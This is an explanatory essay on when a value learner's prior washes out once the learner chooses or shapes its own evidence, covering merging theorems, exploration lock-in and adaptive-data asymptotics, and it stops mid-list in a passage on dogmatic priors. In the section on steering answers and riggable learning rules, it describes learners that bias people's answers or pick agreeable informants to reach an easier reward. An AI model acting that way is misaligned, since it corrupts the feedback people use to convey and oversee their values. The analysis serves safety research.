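# When a value learner influences its own evidence: how to judge whether its prior will wash out

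## Priors, evidence and the theorem that the prior stops mattering

A value learner is a system that infers what people want from their behaviour or feedback and acts on what it has inferred. Engineers build such systems because writing down what people want is hard. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, someone has to supply the reward function, which scores the program's behaviour. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual cycle, in which the designer writes a simple stand-in for the real goal, the program finds an easy, unintended behaviour that scores well, and the designer refines the rule and tries again. Learning the reward function from people is meant to avoid this cycle.

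Before the first answer arrives, a value learner assigns a probability to each hypothesis about what the person wants. These probabilities are its prior, and they may rest on little more than a designer's guess. People usually expect evidence to correct a bad guess, and there are theorems, the best known from 1962, that support this for observers who watch data without influencing it. A value learner's actions can affect the evidence it sees, so whether its prior will stop mattering depends on how it collects that evidence.

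### A learner with two hypotheses

Consider a learner that is unsure whether a person values A or B. It can ask, and the person's answers are right 80% of the time. The learner's observation model is its assumption about how likely each answer is, given what the person values and what the learner did. In this example, the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.8, whichever the person values and whatever the learner did beforehand. The learner's policy is its rule for choosing the next action or question based on its history. Here, the policy is to ask the same question every time.

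The learner revises its probabilities by conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains that possibilities the evidence excludes drop to probability zero, and the probabilities of the rest are multiplied by a common factor so that they sum to one again. With two hypotheses, the arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds after an answer (the posterior odds) equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that answer if A is right divided by its probability if B is right. Each "A" multiplies the odds on A by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each "B" divides them by 4. The combined effect of several answers depends only on how many more there are of one kind than the other, not on their order.

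Suppose two learners, one with a prior of 90% for A and the other with 10%, see the same 20 answers, of which 16 are "A" and 4 are "B". There are 12 more "A" answers than "B" answers, so the likelihood ratio is 4¹², or about 16.8 million. The first learner's odds for A rise from 9:1 to about 151 million:1, and the second's rise from 1:9 to about 1.86 million:1.

| Surplus of "A" answers | Learner starting at 90% | Learner starting at 10% | Gap in percentage points |
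|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 80 |
| 1 | 97.3% | 30.8% | 66.5 |
| 2 | 99.3% | 64.0% | 35.3 |
| 4 | 99.96% | 96.6% | 3.4 |
| 12 | 99.9999993% | 99.99995% | 0.00005 |

The first learner's odds are still 81 times the second's, as they were at the start, but both sets of odds are now so lopsided that this factor no longer matters for anything the learners might do. A prior washes out when its effect on the learner's conclusions shrinks to nothing as evidence accumulates. In this example it happens quickly, since a little over three surplus answers shift the odds by a factor of 81.

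How fast the prior washes out depends on the observation model. If the learners assumed that answers are right only 60% of the time, each surplus answer would multiply the odds by 1.5 instead of 4, and the same 20 answers would leave the first learner at 99.9% and the second at about 93.5%. The observation model, like the prior, is an assumption the learner starts with. If two learners share a mistaken observation model, the mistake does not show up as a disagreement between them.

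### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result, of which the convergence in this example is one case. Their theorem requires two probability measures, P and Q, over infinite sequences of observations x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and a way to measure how far apart P and Q are. It does not require two hypotheses, independent answers or a fixed reliability.

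That measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any single event. After n observations it is

dₙ = sup over E of | P(E | x₁,…,xₙ) − Q(E | x₁,…,xₙ) |

where E runs over every event, including ones that no finite amount of data could settle, such as "the long-run share of 'A' answers is 80%". The distance is 0 when P and Q agree about everything. It is 1 when they disagree as much as two measures can, for instance when one gives probability one to an event to which the other gives probability zero.

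The theorem also has a condition. Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, written Q ≪ P, if P(E) = 0 implies Q(E) = 0 for every event E. Put loosely, P must not rule out anything that could happen under Q. The theorem is then short:

*If Q ≪ P, then dₙ → 0 with Q-probability one.*

The two measures merge, meaning that the probabilities they assign to all future observations converge when both are conditioned on the same data. If the condition also holds in the other direction, they merge with probability one under P as well.

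Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, give two readings of the theorem. If P and Q are the opinions of two observers, the theorem is about agreement. If Q is the process that generates the data and P is the belief of someone trying to predict it, the theorem is about accuracy. Accuracy matters more for judging a value learner, since two learners could agree with each other and both be wrong about the person.

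In the 80% example, both readings come down to the same check. A learner's P is a mixture of two processes, one in which the person values A and one in which the person values B. If A is the truth, absolute continuity holds as long as the learner's prior for A is above zero. A learner that starts at exactly zero stays there, because zero multiplied by 4¹² is still zero. The long-run share of "A" answers separates the two hypotheses perfectly, so the total variation distance between the two learners is the gap between their probabilities for A. That gap starts at 0.8 and is about 0.0000005 after the 20 answers.

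QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* gives a full proof of the theorem. It uses the ratio Zₙ = Q(x₁,…,xₙ)/P(x₁,…,xₙ), which compares how well the two measures predicted the data so far. Under P this ratio is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. A martingale that cannot go below zero must eventually settle down, and absolute continuity ensures that, with Q-probability one, this one settles at a positive number. Once it has nearly settled, further data barely move it, so P and Q must now give nearly the same probabilities to whatever comes next. For the two learners above, the ratio of the second learner's predictions to the first's settles at the ratio of the prior probabilities they gave the true hypothesis, which is 1/9 if the person values A and 9 if the person values B.

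The theorem gives no bound on how long convergence takes, however. QuantEcon simulates two observers of a coin whose bias could be any number between 0 and 1. One starts with a mean estimate of 0.11 for the probability of heads, the other with 0.89, and the true probability is 0.65. After 600 flips their forecasts for the next flip are close, but the total variation distance has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23.

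Strictly speaking, the theorem does not apply to that run. A prior spread smoothly over a continuum gives each exact value probability zero, so both observers have "ruled out" the true bias in the technical sense, and the distance between either observer's forecast of the whole future and the truth stays at 1. Their forecasts for the next flip still converge on 0.65, and the two observers still merge with each other, but proving this requires other theorems. A value learner with a continuous scale of hypotheses, such as how heavily someone weighs cost against comfort, is in the same position. For such a learner, good short-range prediction is a more realistic goal than merging with the truth.

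### Why subjective Bayesians rely on it

Conditionalization specifies how an observer should change a prior, but not which prior to start with. Philosophers call this the problem of the priors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians also require the prior to be free from bias, which often means spreading probability evenly over the possibilities. The obvious objection to the subjective view is that it lets people believe more or less what they like.

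The standard reply to concerns about the choice of prior is that different priors merge, leading to the same conclusions once there is enough evidence, so the choice does little harm. Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage argued in 1963 that this approximate merging is one reason people call empirical research objective. The designer of a value learner can likewise argue that there is no need to agonise over the prior, because people's answers will swamp it.

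The strength of the reply depends largely on absolute continuity, which Pomatto and colleagues show to be sufficient and essentially necessary for merging. Nielsen and Stewart prove in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that without it, Bayesians who share an endless stream of evidence can polarise permanently, with the distance between them tending to 1. They also argue that rationality does not require absolute continuity. When the space of possibilities is large enough, some events must get probability zero, and there is no single measure with respect to which all others are absolutely continuous. Absolute continuity requires a fair amount of agreement before the inquiry begins.

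On the agreement reading, the "probability one" in the theorem is the observer's own probability. The theorem therefore requires the observer to be certain that consensus will come, but does not guarantee it. The philosopher Gordon Belot objects to this required certainty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology*, he thinks such theorems are too strong because they require Bayesians to be fully confident of a success that, in a sense he defines, they typically do not have.

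These worries are manageable when the set of hypotheses about a person's values is small. The designer can give each hypothesis a positive probability and check that the set includes the truth, although that check is rarely easy.

### The expected posterior equals the prior

Conditionalization also ensures that the average of a learner's possible posteriors, weighted by the learner's own probabilities, equals its prior. This seems reassuring in a system that might prefer one conclusion to another.

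Take the learner at 90% for A, about to ask its question. It gives the answer "A" a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the answer "B" the remaining 0.26. An "A" would take it to 97.3%, a "B" to 69.2%. The average is 0.74 × 97.3% + 0.26 × 69.2% = 90%. Nothing here depends on the particular numbers. For any hypothesis H and any set of possible answers x,

Σₓ P(x) · P(H | x) = Σₓ P(H and x) = P(H)

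so the posterior is a martingale under the learner's own probabilities. The learner cannot expect to move its own belief in a chosen direction. If it could foresee that a question would leave it more confident of A, it ought to be more confident already.

The martingale property holds under the learner's own probabilities, and someone who knows more will expect the belief to move. If the person in fact values B, an informed onlooker expects one answer to lower the learner's probability for A from 90% to about 75% on average, as should happen when the learner is learning. The property also doesn't guarantee that the learner will ever learn anything, because it fixes only the average of the learner's possible updated beliefs, not their spread. If a question has no bearing on A or B, the learner stays at 90% whatever the answer, and the average is still 90%.

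It also matters that the learner plans and updates with the same probabilities. Suppose the planning part of the system predicts that a certain phrasing of the question will always bring the answer "A", while the updating part still treats that answer as 80% reliable. The planning part can then predict with certainty that the system's belief in A will rise from 90% to 97.3%. If believing A would also make reward easier to collect, the system has an incentive to use that phrasing.

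### One stream of data for both learners

The theorem assumes that both learners condition on the same data, and that the law generating the data does not depend on what either learner believes. This is the assumption that matters most for a value learner, and it is easy to miss because it is implicit in the notation, where the formula for dₙ has the same x₁,…,xₙ behind both conditioning bars. In the worked example, it means that the person would have given the same 16 "A" and 4 "B" answers to either learner.

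Research on merging has relaxed other assumptions but kept the one that observers update on the same information. Huttegger (2015), in *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics*, for example, keeps it but allows observers to be uncertain about what they have observed. He finds that merging still occurs when the uncertain evidence is "solid" and generally fails when it is "fluid".

The assumption is close to true for observers of coin flips or eclipses. But when a learner acts, its prior helps determine its actions, which in turn help determine its data. Two learners with different priors may then never see the same stream, so we can no longer use the theorem to compare them. A more limited guarantee still holds for the observations that a learner's own policy produces. A value learner can break the assumption by choosing its queries, changing the answers, or steering the rule that turns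 answers into values.

Choosing queries is the most innocent of these, since every learner that asks questions has to do it. Suppose a learner can ask a useful question, which people who value A and people who value B answer differently, or a dull one, which both groups answer in the same way. Conditionalization preserves the ratio between the probabilities of hypotheses that predict the evidence equally well. So if two learners start out 90% and 10% confident in A and ask only the dull question, they will still be at 90% and 10% after a thousand answers, even though both have updated correctly. The prior itself can cause this: if the useful question takes time or annoys the person, a learner that is already 90% sure of A may decide it isn't worth asking.

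Changing the answers does more damage, because the learner keeps receiving evidence that looks convincing. Suppose the learner does something before each question, perhaps in how it describes the options, that leads people to answer "A" 80% of the time whatever they value. Sixteen "A" answers out of 20 are then equally likely from either kind of person, so the correct likelihood ratio is 1. A learner whose observation model leaves out its own influence will still compute 4¹² and become almost certain of A. If the model included that influence, the learner would correctly give the uninformative answers no weight and stay at its prior, so the prior would still not wash out.

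A learner can steer its learning rule even when every answer is honest and it knows where each one came from. The learning rule is the mapping from complete histories to probabilities over reward functions, and designers can write one that doesn't amount to finding out a fact about the person. Suppose the rule has the learner adopt the verdict of whichever of two people it consults, and the learner knows that one will say "A" and the other "B". It can then choose its conclusion by choosing whom to consult. Armstrong and colleagues call a rule riggable when its expected result depends on the learner's policy in this way, and uninfluenceable when it amounts to Bayesian learning of something the environment has already fixed. They point out that once a system learns its reward function and maximises it at the same time, human feedback becomes a target for optimisation. If A is easier to satisfy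 than B, a system that maximises the reward it expects to end up with will consult the person who says "A".

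## Stating what convergence still holds when the learner acts

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem still applies to a learner that chooses its own actions, provided we fix the learner's policy first. Its guarantee is then weaker because it is on-policy, meaning that it covers only the observations that the learner's own policy produces.

### Merging along the learner's own path

For a given policy, the learner's actions and the observations that follow them can be treated as one random process. An environment here is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation after any history of actions and observations. A hypothesis about what a person wants, combined with the observation model, is an environment because the two together give a probability for every answer to every question.

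Suppose the learner has a finite or countably infinite list of environments, with prior weights w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on. Under the chosen policy, environment i produces a process Qᵢ over whole histories. The learner's forecast of everything that will happen to it is the weighted mixture P of these processes. For every event E,

P(E) = Σᵢ wᵢ Qᵢ(E) ≥ w · Q(E)

where Q is the process that the true environment produces and w is that environment's prior weight. The inequality holds because the sum includes the term w · Q(E) and has no negative terms. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, calls this relation dominance, and absolute continuity follows from it at once: if w is above zero and P(E) is zero, then Q(E) must be zero too. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem does the rest. With probability one under the true process, the learner's forecasts of its own future observations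 merge with the truth.

This argument does not depend on where the policy came from. Even if the learner computed the policy from its prior, and avoids certain questions because of that prior, the policy is still a fixed rule from histories to actions, and the inequality holds for every such rule.

Dominance also limits how badly the learner can predict along the way. If w is the learner's prior weight on the true environment, then on any history it gave the events that occurred at least w times the probability that a forecaster who knew the true environment would have given them. Its total log loss therefore exceeds that forecaster's by at most log₂(1/w) bits, however long it runs. This limit is about 3.3 bits for a prior weight of 10% and about 20 bits for a weight of one in a million. So a poor prior does little lasting harm to prediction as long as it does not rule out the truth, and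 the more serious losses come from observations that the learner never makes.

### The value of the policy the learner follows

Reinforcement learning rates a policy by its value, which is the expected total of future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Leike shows that the error in the learner's estimate of its own policy's value is at most the total variation distance between P and Q. Merging drives that distance to zero, so the error also goes to zero, which is called on-policy value convergence. This holds with probability one for any learner whose forecasts merge with the truth. Marcus Hutter proved a weaker version in 2005, showing that the expected error vanishes for Bayesian mixtures.

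The result extends to some learners with a continuous range of hypotheses, whose predictions do not fully merge with the truth. If the learner's planning horizon stays bounded, it is enough for its forecasts of the next few observations to become accurate. Laplace's rule for coin flips, which estimates the chance of heads from a slightly smoothed share of past heads, meets this weaker requirement for every possible bias of the coin.

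The guarantee doesn't cover the value of policies that the learner doesn't follow. Leike (2016), in *Exploration Potential*, points out that the learner's model need not converge to the truth, and that the learner may never find out what the best policy is worth. The learner may underrate that policy, avoid it as a result, and never collect the evidence that would correct the estimate.

The other gap is specific to value learners. In Leike's setting, each observation includes the reward, whereas a value learner often has to infer the reward from answers. The earlier learner that asks only the dull question predicts every answer as well as possible, yet its belief in A stays at 90%. If it acts on that belief and the person values B, its estimate of how well it is serving the person stays wrong forever. On-policy convergence applies to the feedback a value learner receives, and extends to the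 person's actual values only as far as that feedback reveals them.

### Why learners with different priors need not agree

Suppose an assistant orders lunch for someone every day and counts a thumbs-up as a reward of 1 and a thumbs-down as 0. The usual café earns a thumbs-up 60% of the time. A new café would earn one 90% of the time if the person values variety, but only 20% if they value routine. Each day, the assistant orders from the café it thinks is more likely to earn a thumbs-up.

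If the assistant starts with a 30% probability that the person values variety, it expects the new café to please them 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 20% = 41% of the time, so it stays with the usual one. An assistant that starts at 70% expects 69%, so it tries the new café. The assistant tries the new café only if its starting probability is above 4/7, or about 57%.

Now suppose the person does value variety. From the first day, the 30% learner correctly forecasts a 60% chance of a thumbs-up each day and correctly estimates the value of its own policy, so it has nothing left to learn on-policy. But it never discovers that it could get a thumbs-up 90% of the time, because either verdict on the usual café is equally likely under both hypotheses and leaves its belief at 30%.

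The 70% learner gets useful evidence. Each thumbs-up for the new café multiplies its odds on variety by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and each thumbs-down divides them by 0.8/0.1 = 8. It will usually become almost certain of the truth. But one time in ten, its first order from the new café gets a thumbs-down, which lowers it from 70% to about 23%. It then returns to the usual café for good and stays at 23%.

The theorem applies to both learners, but each with respect to a different process. One learner never orders from the new café and the other does so on its first order, so the two processes have no histories in common, and merging with one does not imply merging with the other. Both learners update correctly, so their disagreement comes from their policies. If we gave the 30% learner a record of 20 orders from the new café, 18 of them with a thumbs-up, its odds on variety would rise from 3:7 to almost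 4 billion:1.

Leike proposes measuring what such a learner is missing with a quantity he calls exploration potential. Each environment on the learner's list has a best policy, and there may be a gap between that policy's value in that environment and the learner's current estimate of its value. Exploration potential is the average of these gaps, weighted by the learner's posterior. For the 30% learner, if the person values variety, the best policy is always to order from the new café. That policy would be worth 0.9, but the learner's estimate is 0.41, so the gap is 0.49. If the person values routine, the best policy is to stay with the usual café, and the learner's estimate of 0.6 is correct, so the gap is zero. The exploration potential is therefore 0.3 × 0.49, or about 0.15, and it never falls.

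Leike proves that a learner can reach optimal behaviour in the long run by exploring until this quantity goes to zero and gradually switching to the policy that looks best. If no very different policy comes arbitrarily close to the best one, every learner that reaches optimal behaviour must drive the quantity to zero. A designer can monitor the quantity during a run, because calculating it doesn't require knowing which environment is the true one. But it depends on the prior, so a learner that gives the variety hypothesis very little weight will also calculate that very little is left to explore.

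### Why choosing the questions does no harm by itself

One might suspect that the 70% learner's record is worth less because the learner picked its own evidence. Bayesian updating needs no correction for this. Write θ for what the person wants, xⱼ for the j-th question and yⱼ for the answer. The probability of a whole record is then

P(record | θ) = Πⱼ Λ(xⱼ | earlier record) · P(yⱼ | xⱼ, θ)

where Λ is the rule for choosing the next question. The factors involving Λ are the same for every θ, so they cancel when the learner compares hypotheses. Only the answers count. If the learner asks a useful question after each "A" and a dull one after each "B", a surplus of three "A" answers to useful questions still multiplies its odds by 4³, exactly as it would if someone had fixed the list of questions in advance.

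Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, prove this for insurers who decide which claims to investigate, and they state the assumptions. The first is that the choice of question may depend on the record but, given the record, doesn't depend on θ. An assistant that asks about comfort only when the person looks tired, and doesn't record how the person looked, violates this assumption if tired people tend to value comfort more. The fact that it asked is then evidence about θ, which the usual formula leaves out. The second assumption is that each answer depends only on θ and the current question, which fails if an earlier question changes how the person answers a later one.

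Although the updating formula is the same as for independent data, the posteriors behave differently over time. The 30% learner applies Bayes' rule correctly every day, but the rule doesn't require it to visit the new café.

### When posteriors converge to the truth

Revelas and colleagues prove that the posterior always converges, whatever the rule for choosing questions, because it is a martingale that stays between 0 and 1. This convergence holds under the learner's own probabilities. Leike shows that, for a countable list of hypotheses, it also holds under the true process if the truth has positive prior weight.

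The posterior's limit need not be the truth. Convergence to the truth requires what Revelas and colleagues call recovery, which means that θ can be worked out from the complete, infinite record of questions and answers. If recovery holds, the posterior converges to certainty about the true θ. The converse also holds, because if the posterior concentrates on the truth, θ can be recovered from its limit. The 30% learner's infinite record consists of verdicts on the usual café, which look the same whichever value the person holds, so recovery fails.

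A simulation by Revelas and colleagues shows a subtler failure, in which the learner keeps receiving informative data. An insurer chooses which claims to investigate for fraud. Each claim has two characteristics between 0 and 1, and each characteristic has an unknown weight that determines how strongly it points to fraud. Both true weights are 1, but the prior is centred on 2 for the first and 1 for the second. When the insurer always investigated the claim that looked most likely to be fraudulent, it picked the claim with both characteristics equal to 1 every time. Over 50 runs of 1,000 investigations, the estimates of both weights settled on wrong values. When the insurer instead drew claims at random, with probabilities proportional to how suspicious they looked, the estimates settled on the true values.

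A claim with both characteristics equal to 1 reveals the sum of the weights but nothing about their difference. Because the prior gives both weights the same variance and no correlation, learning the sum doesn't change beliefs about the difference. The prior therefore washes out for the sum, which moves from 3 to its true value of 2, but not for the difference, which stays at its prior value of 1. The estimates of the two weights should approach 1.5 and 0.5, which are wrong. A value learner that only offers trips that are both cheap and comfortable will have the same trouble separating the weight a person puts on cost from the weight they put on comfort.

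Recovery is hard to verify directly. *Bayesian Risk-averse Model Predictive Control with Consistency and Stability Guarantees* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a more concrete condition for controllers, which steer a physical system while estimating its unknown parameters. A situation has a blind region if it leaves some hypotheses impossible to tell apart. The paper proves that the posterior converges to the truth if the true parameter has positive prior weight and the situations the system keeps returning to have no blind region in common, in a sense the paper makes precise. This means no single situation has to separate all the hypotheses. For example, if one question only separates A from B and C, and another only separates C from A and B, a learner that keeps asking both will separate all three. The proof covers a countable set of parameter values.

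### The Bernstein–von Mises theorem

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem is the classic result on priors washing out for continuous parameters. It concerns independent observations from a family of distributions indexed by a finite set of numbers. As data accumulate, the posterior approaches a normal distribution that does not depend on the prior. This distribution is centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, the parameter value that makes the data most probable. The Fisher information, a measure of how much the data reveal about the parameter, determines its variance.

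As a result, for independent data and almost any reasonable prior, a Bayesian's credible intervals eventually become valid confidence intervals too. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions, whatever that value is.

Du, Nair and Janson (2025), in *Bernstein-von Mises for Adaptively Collected Data*, extend the theorem to learners that choose their own questions. At each step, the learner uses any rule it likes to pick a vector x from the record so far, and then observes a number y equal to x·β plus normal noise of known variance σ². The unknown is β, which could hold the weights that a person puts on cost, comfort and so on. Collect the chosen vectors as the rows of a matrix X. The smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX, λ_min, then measures how much information the learner has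 about the combination of weights it has probed least, and the largest, λ_max, does the same for the combination it has probed most. The theorem has two conditions:

- λ_min grows without bound, and log λ_max becomes negligible compared with λ_min.
- The prior density is continuous, and is positive at the true β.

The total variation distance between the posterior and the normal distribution with mean β̂, the maximum likelihood estimate, and covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹ then goes to zero in probability. An insurer that always investigates the same kind of claim would fail the first condition because its λ_min stays at zero. Lai and Wei showed in 1982 that this condition is nearly necessary even for the maximum likelihood estimate to converge to the truth.

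Many ordinary learners fail the condition on log λ_max. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and sees only that arm's reward. Efficient bandit algorithms try the inferior arms only about log n times in n steps, so log λ_max and λ_min grow at the same rate. For bandits, though, Du and colleagues prove the result under the weaker condition that the number of times the learner tries each arm grows without bound, however slowly. The prior density must also be bounded. A version for a fixed sampling rule covers yes-or-no answers and other common kinds of data, although the normal approximation can be poor for someone who says yes almost every time.

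Revelas and colleagues conjecture that a selection strategy finds the truth if XᵀX/n converges to a fixed, invertible matrix. Based on their simulations, they suggest that this condition may also be necessary. The bandit result shows that it cannot be necessary in general. If the learner tries an arm log n times, that arm contributes nothing to the limit of XᵀX/n, so the limit is not invertible, but the estimate for that arm still converges.

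### Slow washing out, and intervals that stay wrong

Du and colleagues warn that the prior may wash out only at a logarithmic rate, because the speed depends on the arm that the learner has tried least. For example, if the prior for an arm counts as much as one observation, the prior makes up 1/(1 + k) of the estimate after k tries. The table compares an arm that the learner tries on half of all steps with one that it tries ln n times in n steps.

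| Steps | Prior's share, arm tried half the time | Prior's share, arm tried ln n times |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002% | 7% |

Both columns go to zero, so the theorem covers both arms. But in any run of realistic length, the prior still noticeably affects the estimate for the neglected arm. The simulations by Du and colleagues fit this pattern. With two arms and 10,000 steps, the posterior approached its normal limit fastest when the arms were equally good, and more slowly the more they differed. The worse an option seems, the less a learner tests it, so the prior for that option takes longer to wash out.

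Even when the prior has washed out, the learner's stated confidence may be wrong. Standard confidence intervals for adaptive data rely on a condition called stability, which requires the amount of information gathered in each direction to become predictable in advance. Du and colleagues show that the prior washes out without assuming stability. But without stability, the maximum likelihood estimate may not be normally distributed across repetitions, so the standard confidence interval may not contain the true value at the stated rate. The credible interval converges to the standard confidence interval, so it has the same problem.

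Their example is Thompson sampling, in which the learner picks each arm with the probability it currently gives to that arm being the best. They simulated two arms over two batches of 10,000 samples each, 200,000 times. The 95% credible interval for the difference between the arms contained the true difference about 95% of the time, except when the arms were nearly equal. In that case, the interval contained the true difference too often for some differences and too rarely for others, even though the posterior was closest to its normal limit. For a value learner, nearly equal arms correspond to a person who hardly prefers one option to the other. Two learners with different priors could agree about such a person, and both could report 95% intervals that contain the true preference more or less often than 95% of the time.

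If the prior is correct, credible intervals still have the right coverage on average over the people it describes. Coverage can fail for a particular person, which matters when judging how a learner treats that person rather than a population.

### Three things to check

All these results rest on versions of the same three requirements, which a judge can check in order.

1. **The prior includes the truth.** The true hypothesis needs positive weight or, on a continuous scale, positive density. The size of the weight affects how long the prior lasts, but only a zero is beyond repair by any amount of data.

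2. **The observation model is correct.** It has to give the right probability for each answer, given what the person wants, what the learner asked and anything else the learner did that affects the answer. An environment combines a hypothesis about values with an observation model, so an error in the model can leave the true environment off the list even when the person's true values are on it.

3. **Information about every quantity that matters grows without bound.** This must happen under the policy that the learner actually follows, and the total amount of data is no guide to it. A quantity matters if some decision depends on it. Leike gives the example of three arms with average rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and −1. The third arm yields as much information per try as the others, but a learner has little reason to measure it precisely once it is clearly the worst.

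The 30% learner in the café example meets the first two requirements but not the third, even though its forecasts are accurate every day. Accurate forecasts therefore cannot show that a learner meets the third requirement. Judging that requires looking at which questions the learner asks and which options it tries, and whether it keeps returning to the ones that could prove it wrong.

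## Checking whether the learner asks the questions that could correct it

A learner has reason to ask a question only if it expects the answer to be worth the effort of getting it. That expectation comes from the learner's current beliefs, so a mistaken prior can make the one question that would correct it seem not worth asking. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly for sellers trying to find the right price, and much of what they found applies to value learners.

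### How a learner locks itself in

Suppose an assistant does one of two tasks for a person each day, and counts approval as a reward of 1 and disapproval as 0. It knows that task A earns approval half the time, so A's expected reward is 0.5. The person approves of task B with a probability of either 0.8 or 0.3, depending on what they value, and the assistant can find out which only by doing B.

If p is the assistant's probability for 0.8, it expects B to be worth 0.8p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.5p. An assistant that maximises immediate reward does B only if this exceeds 0.5, so p must be above 0.4. If p starts at 0.3, the assistant never does B and p stays at 0.3, as with the earlier assistant that never ordered from the new café.

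An assistant that starts at 0.5 does try B. Each approval multiplies its odds on 0.8 by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, and each disapproval divides them by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. If 0.8 is the truth, four short runs of answers are enough to end its experiments with B:

| Answers from B | Probability for 0.8 afterwards | Chance of this run |
|---|---|---|
| Disapproval | 22% | 20% |
| Approval, disapproval, disapproval | 18% | 3.2% |
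| Approval, disapproval, approval, disapproval | 37% | 2.6% |
| Approval, approval, disapproval, disapproval | 37% | 2.6% |

So the assistant has about a 28% chance of giving up on B within four tries. The chance that it ever gives up is only a little higher, about 31%, because an assistant that hasn't given up after the first few tries is usually close to certain of the truth.

Only pessimistic mistakes last. An assistant that underestimates B stops doing B and so gets no more answers that could correct it, whereas one that overestimates B keeps doing B and is corrected by the answers. *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (2020) makes the general point about decision rules that depend only on the current posterior. Once such a rule abandons an option, the estimate for that option never changes again, so there is a positive chance of choosing something worse forever.

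The same paper describes a second way to miss useful evidence. One of 100 options might never give the highest reward but reveal more than the others about an unknown that affects them all. Many bandit algorithms ignore that option because they rank options by likely reward, without counting what they would learn. A value learner's direct question to the person is often such an option, since asking earns no approval itself but the answer bears on many later choices.

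### What patience changes

One might object that no sensible designer would build a learner that considers only today's results. A patient learner will accept a small expected loss now to find out whether B is good, because if it is, the learner can do B every day from then on.

This reply is correct but incomplete. Suppose the assistant discounts, so that a reward tomorrow counts for γ times as much as the same reward today. The table shows the best policy for three values of γ. The last column is for an assistant that starts at 50% when the true value is 0.8.

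| Discount factor γ | Does B when p is above | Chance of wrongly abandoning B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only today counts) | 40% | 31% |
| 0.9 | about 13% | about 8% |
| 0.99 | about 2% | about 1% |

An assistant with γ = 0.9 that starts at 30% now tries B, but one that starts at 5% still doesn't. At 5%, doing B today is worth 0.325, which is 0.175 less than doing A. If B is good, the assistant can gain 0.3 a day from tomorrow onwards, which adds up to 2.7 after discounting. With a 5% chance of that, the expected gain is 0.135, so trying B would lose more than it gains even if one try revealed the truth with certainty. The same calculation gives a threshold above zero for any discount factor below 1.

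In 1974, the economist Michael Rothschild asked whether a seller who follows the best possible policy is certain to learn the true demand for the product eventually (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010, *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*). He proved that the answer is in general no for a seller who chooses from a finite set of prices and discounts future profits. Andrew McLennan showed in 1984 that the answer can also be no when the seller can set any price in a range. Brezzi and Lai (2000) later generalised Rothschild's result in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*.

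*Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988) gives a still more general result, that a discounting agent's best policy learns everything in some cases and not in others. *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data* (Easley and Kiefer, 1989) adds that there is always a nearly optimal policy that learns every parameter the data can identify, but other policies just as close to optimal behave very differently in the long run. A value learner's high expected reward is therefore poor evidence that it will find the truth.

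Whether lock-in counts as an error depends on the objective. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) distinguishes three schools of research on such problems. The school that follows Herbert Robbins considers average reward over an infinite future and prioritizes finding the better option. The other two balance learning against immediate reward, with weights that depend on the discount factor or the number of rounds left. By their standards, an assistant at 5% that never tries B is acting correctly. The person may disagree, especially if the designer chose the discount factor for computational convenience.

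### Plenty of feedback and nothing learned

The assistants above stop learning because they abandon an option. Harrison and colleagues describe a learner that gets unpredictable feedback every day and still stops learning. The learner is a seller who knows that one of two demand models is true, but not which one. In one example, the probability of a sale at price x is 1.4 − 0.9x under the first model and 0.8 − 0.3x under the second. The seller always sets the price with the highest expected revenue for the next customer and updates by Bayes' rule after each one.

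The two lines cross at a price of 1, where both models predict a sale half the time. If the seller's probability for the second model is 2/3, a price of 1 has the highest expected revenue. The seller updates correctly after each customer, but the probability stays at 2/3 because both models predicted a sale equally often. The best price is about 0.78 under the first model and 1.33 under the second, so for as long as the price stays at 1, the seller loses about 8% of the possible revenue if the first model is true and 6% if the second is. Harrison and colleagues show that prices can also drift towards the uninformative price and stay there when the seller starts with a probability other than 2/3.

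A value learner that adjusts something by degrees could get stuck in the same way. For example, an assistant that is unsure whether a person wants brief or thorough reports might settle on a medium length that both kinds of people like equally often. It would then collect ratings every day without ever learning which kind of person it has.

### Dogmatic priors

So far the prior has protected one particular choice, but Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a prior can protect almost any behaviour, even if it rules nothing out. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected discounted reward and gives positive weight to every computable environment. Its prior therefore meets the requirement of including the truth, provided the true environment is computable.

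The construction has four steps:

1. Pick any computable policy π, such as "always do task A", and any ordinary prior that includes every computable environment. Call the resulting mixture of environments ξ.
2. Define a new environment ν. As long as the agent follows π, ν produces observations and rewards with exactly the same probabilities as ξ. From the agent's first deviation onwards, ν gives a reward of 0 forever.
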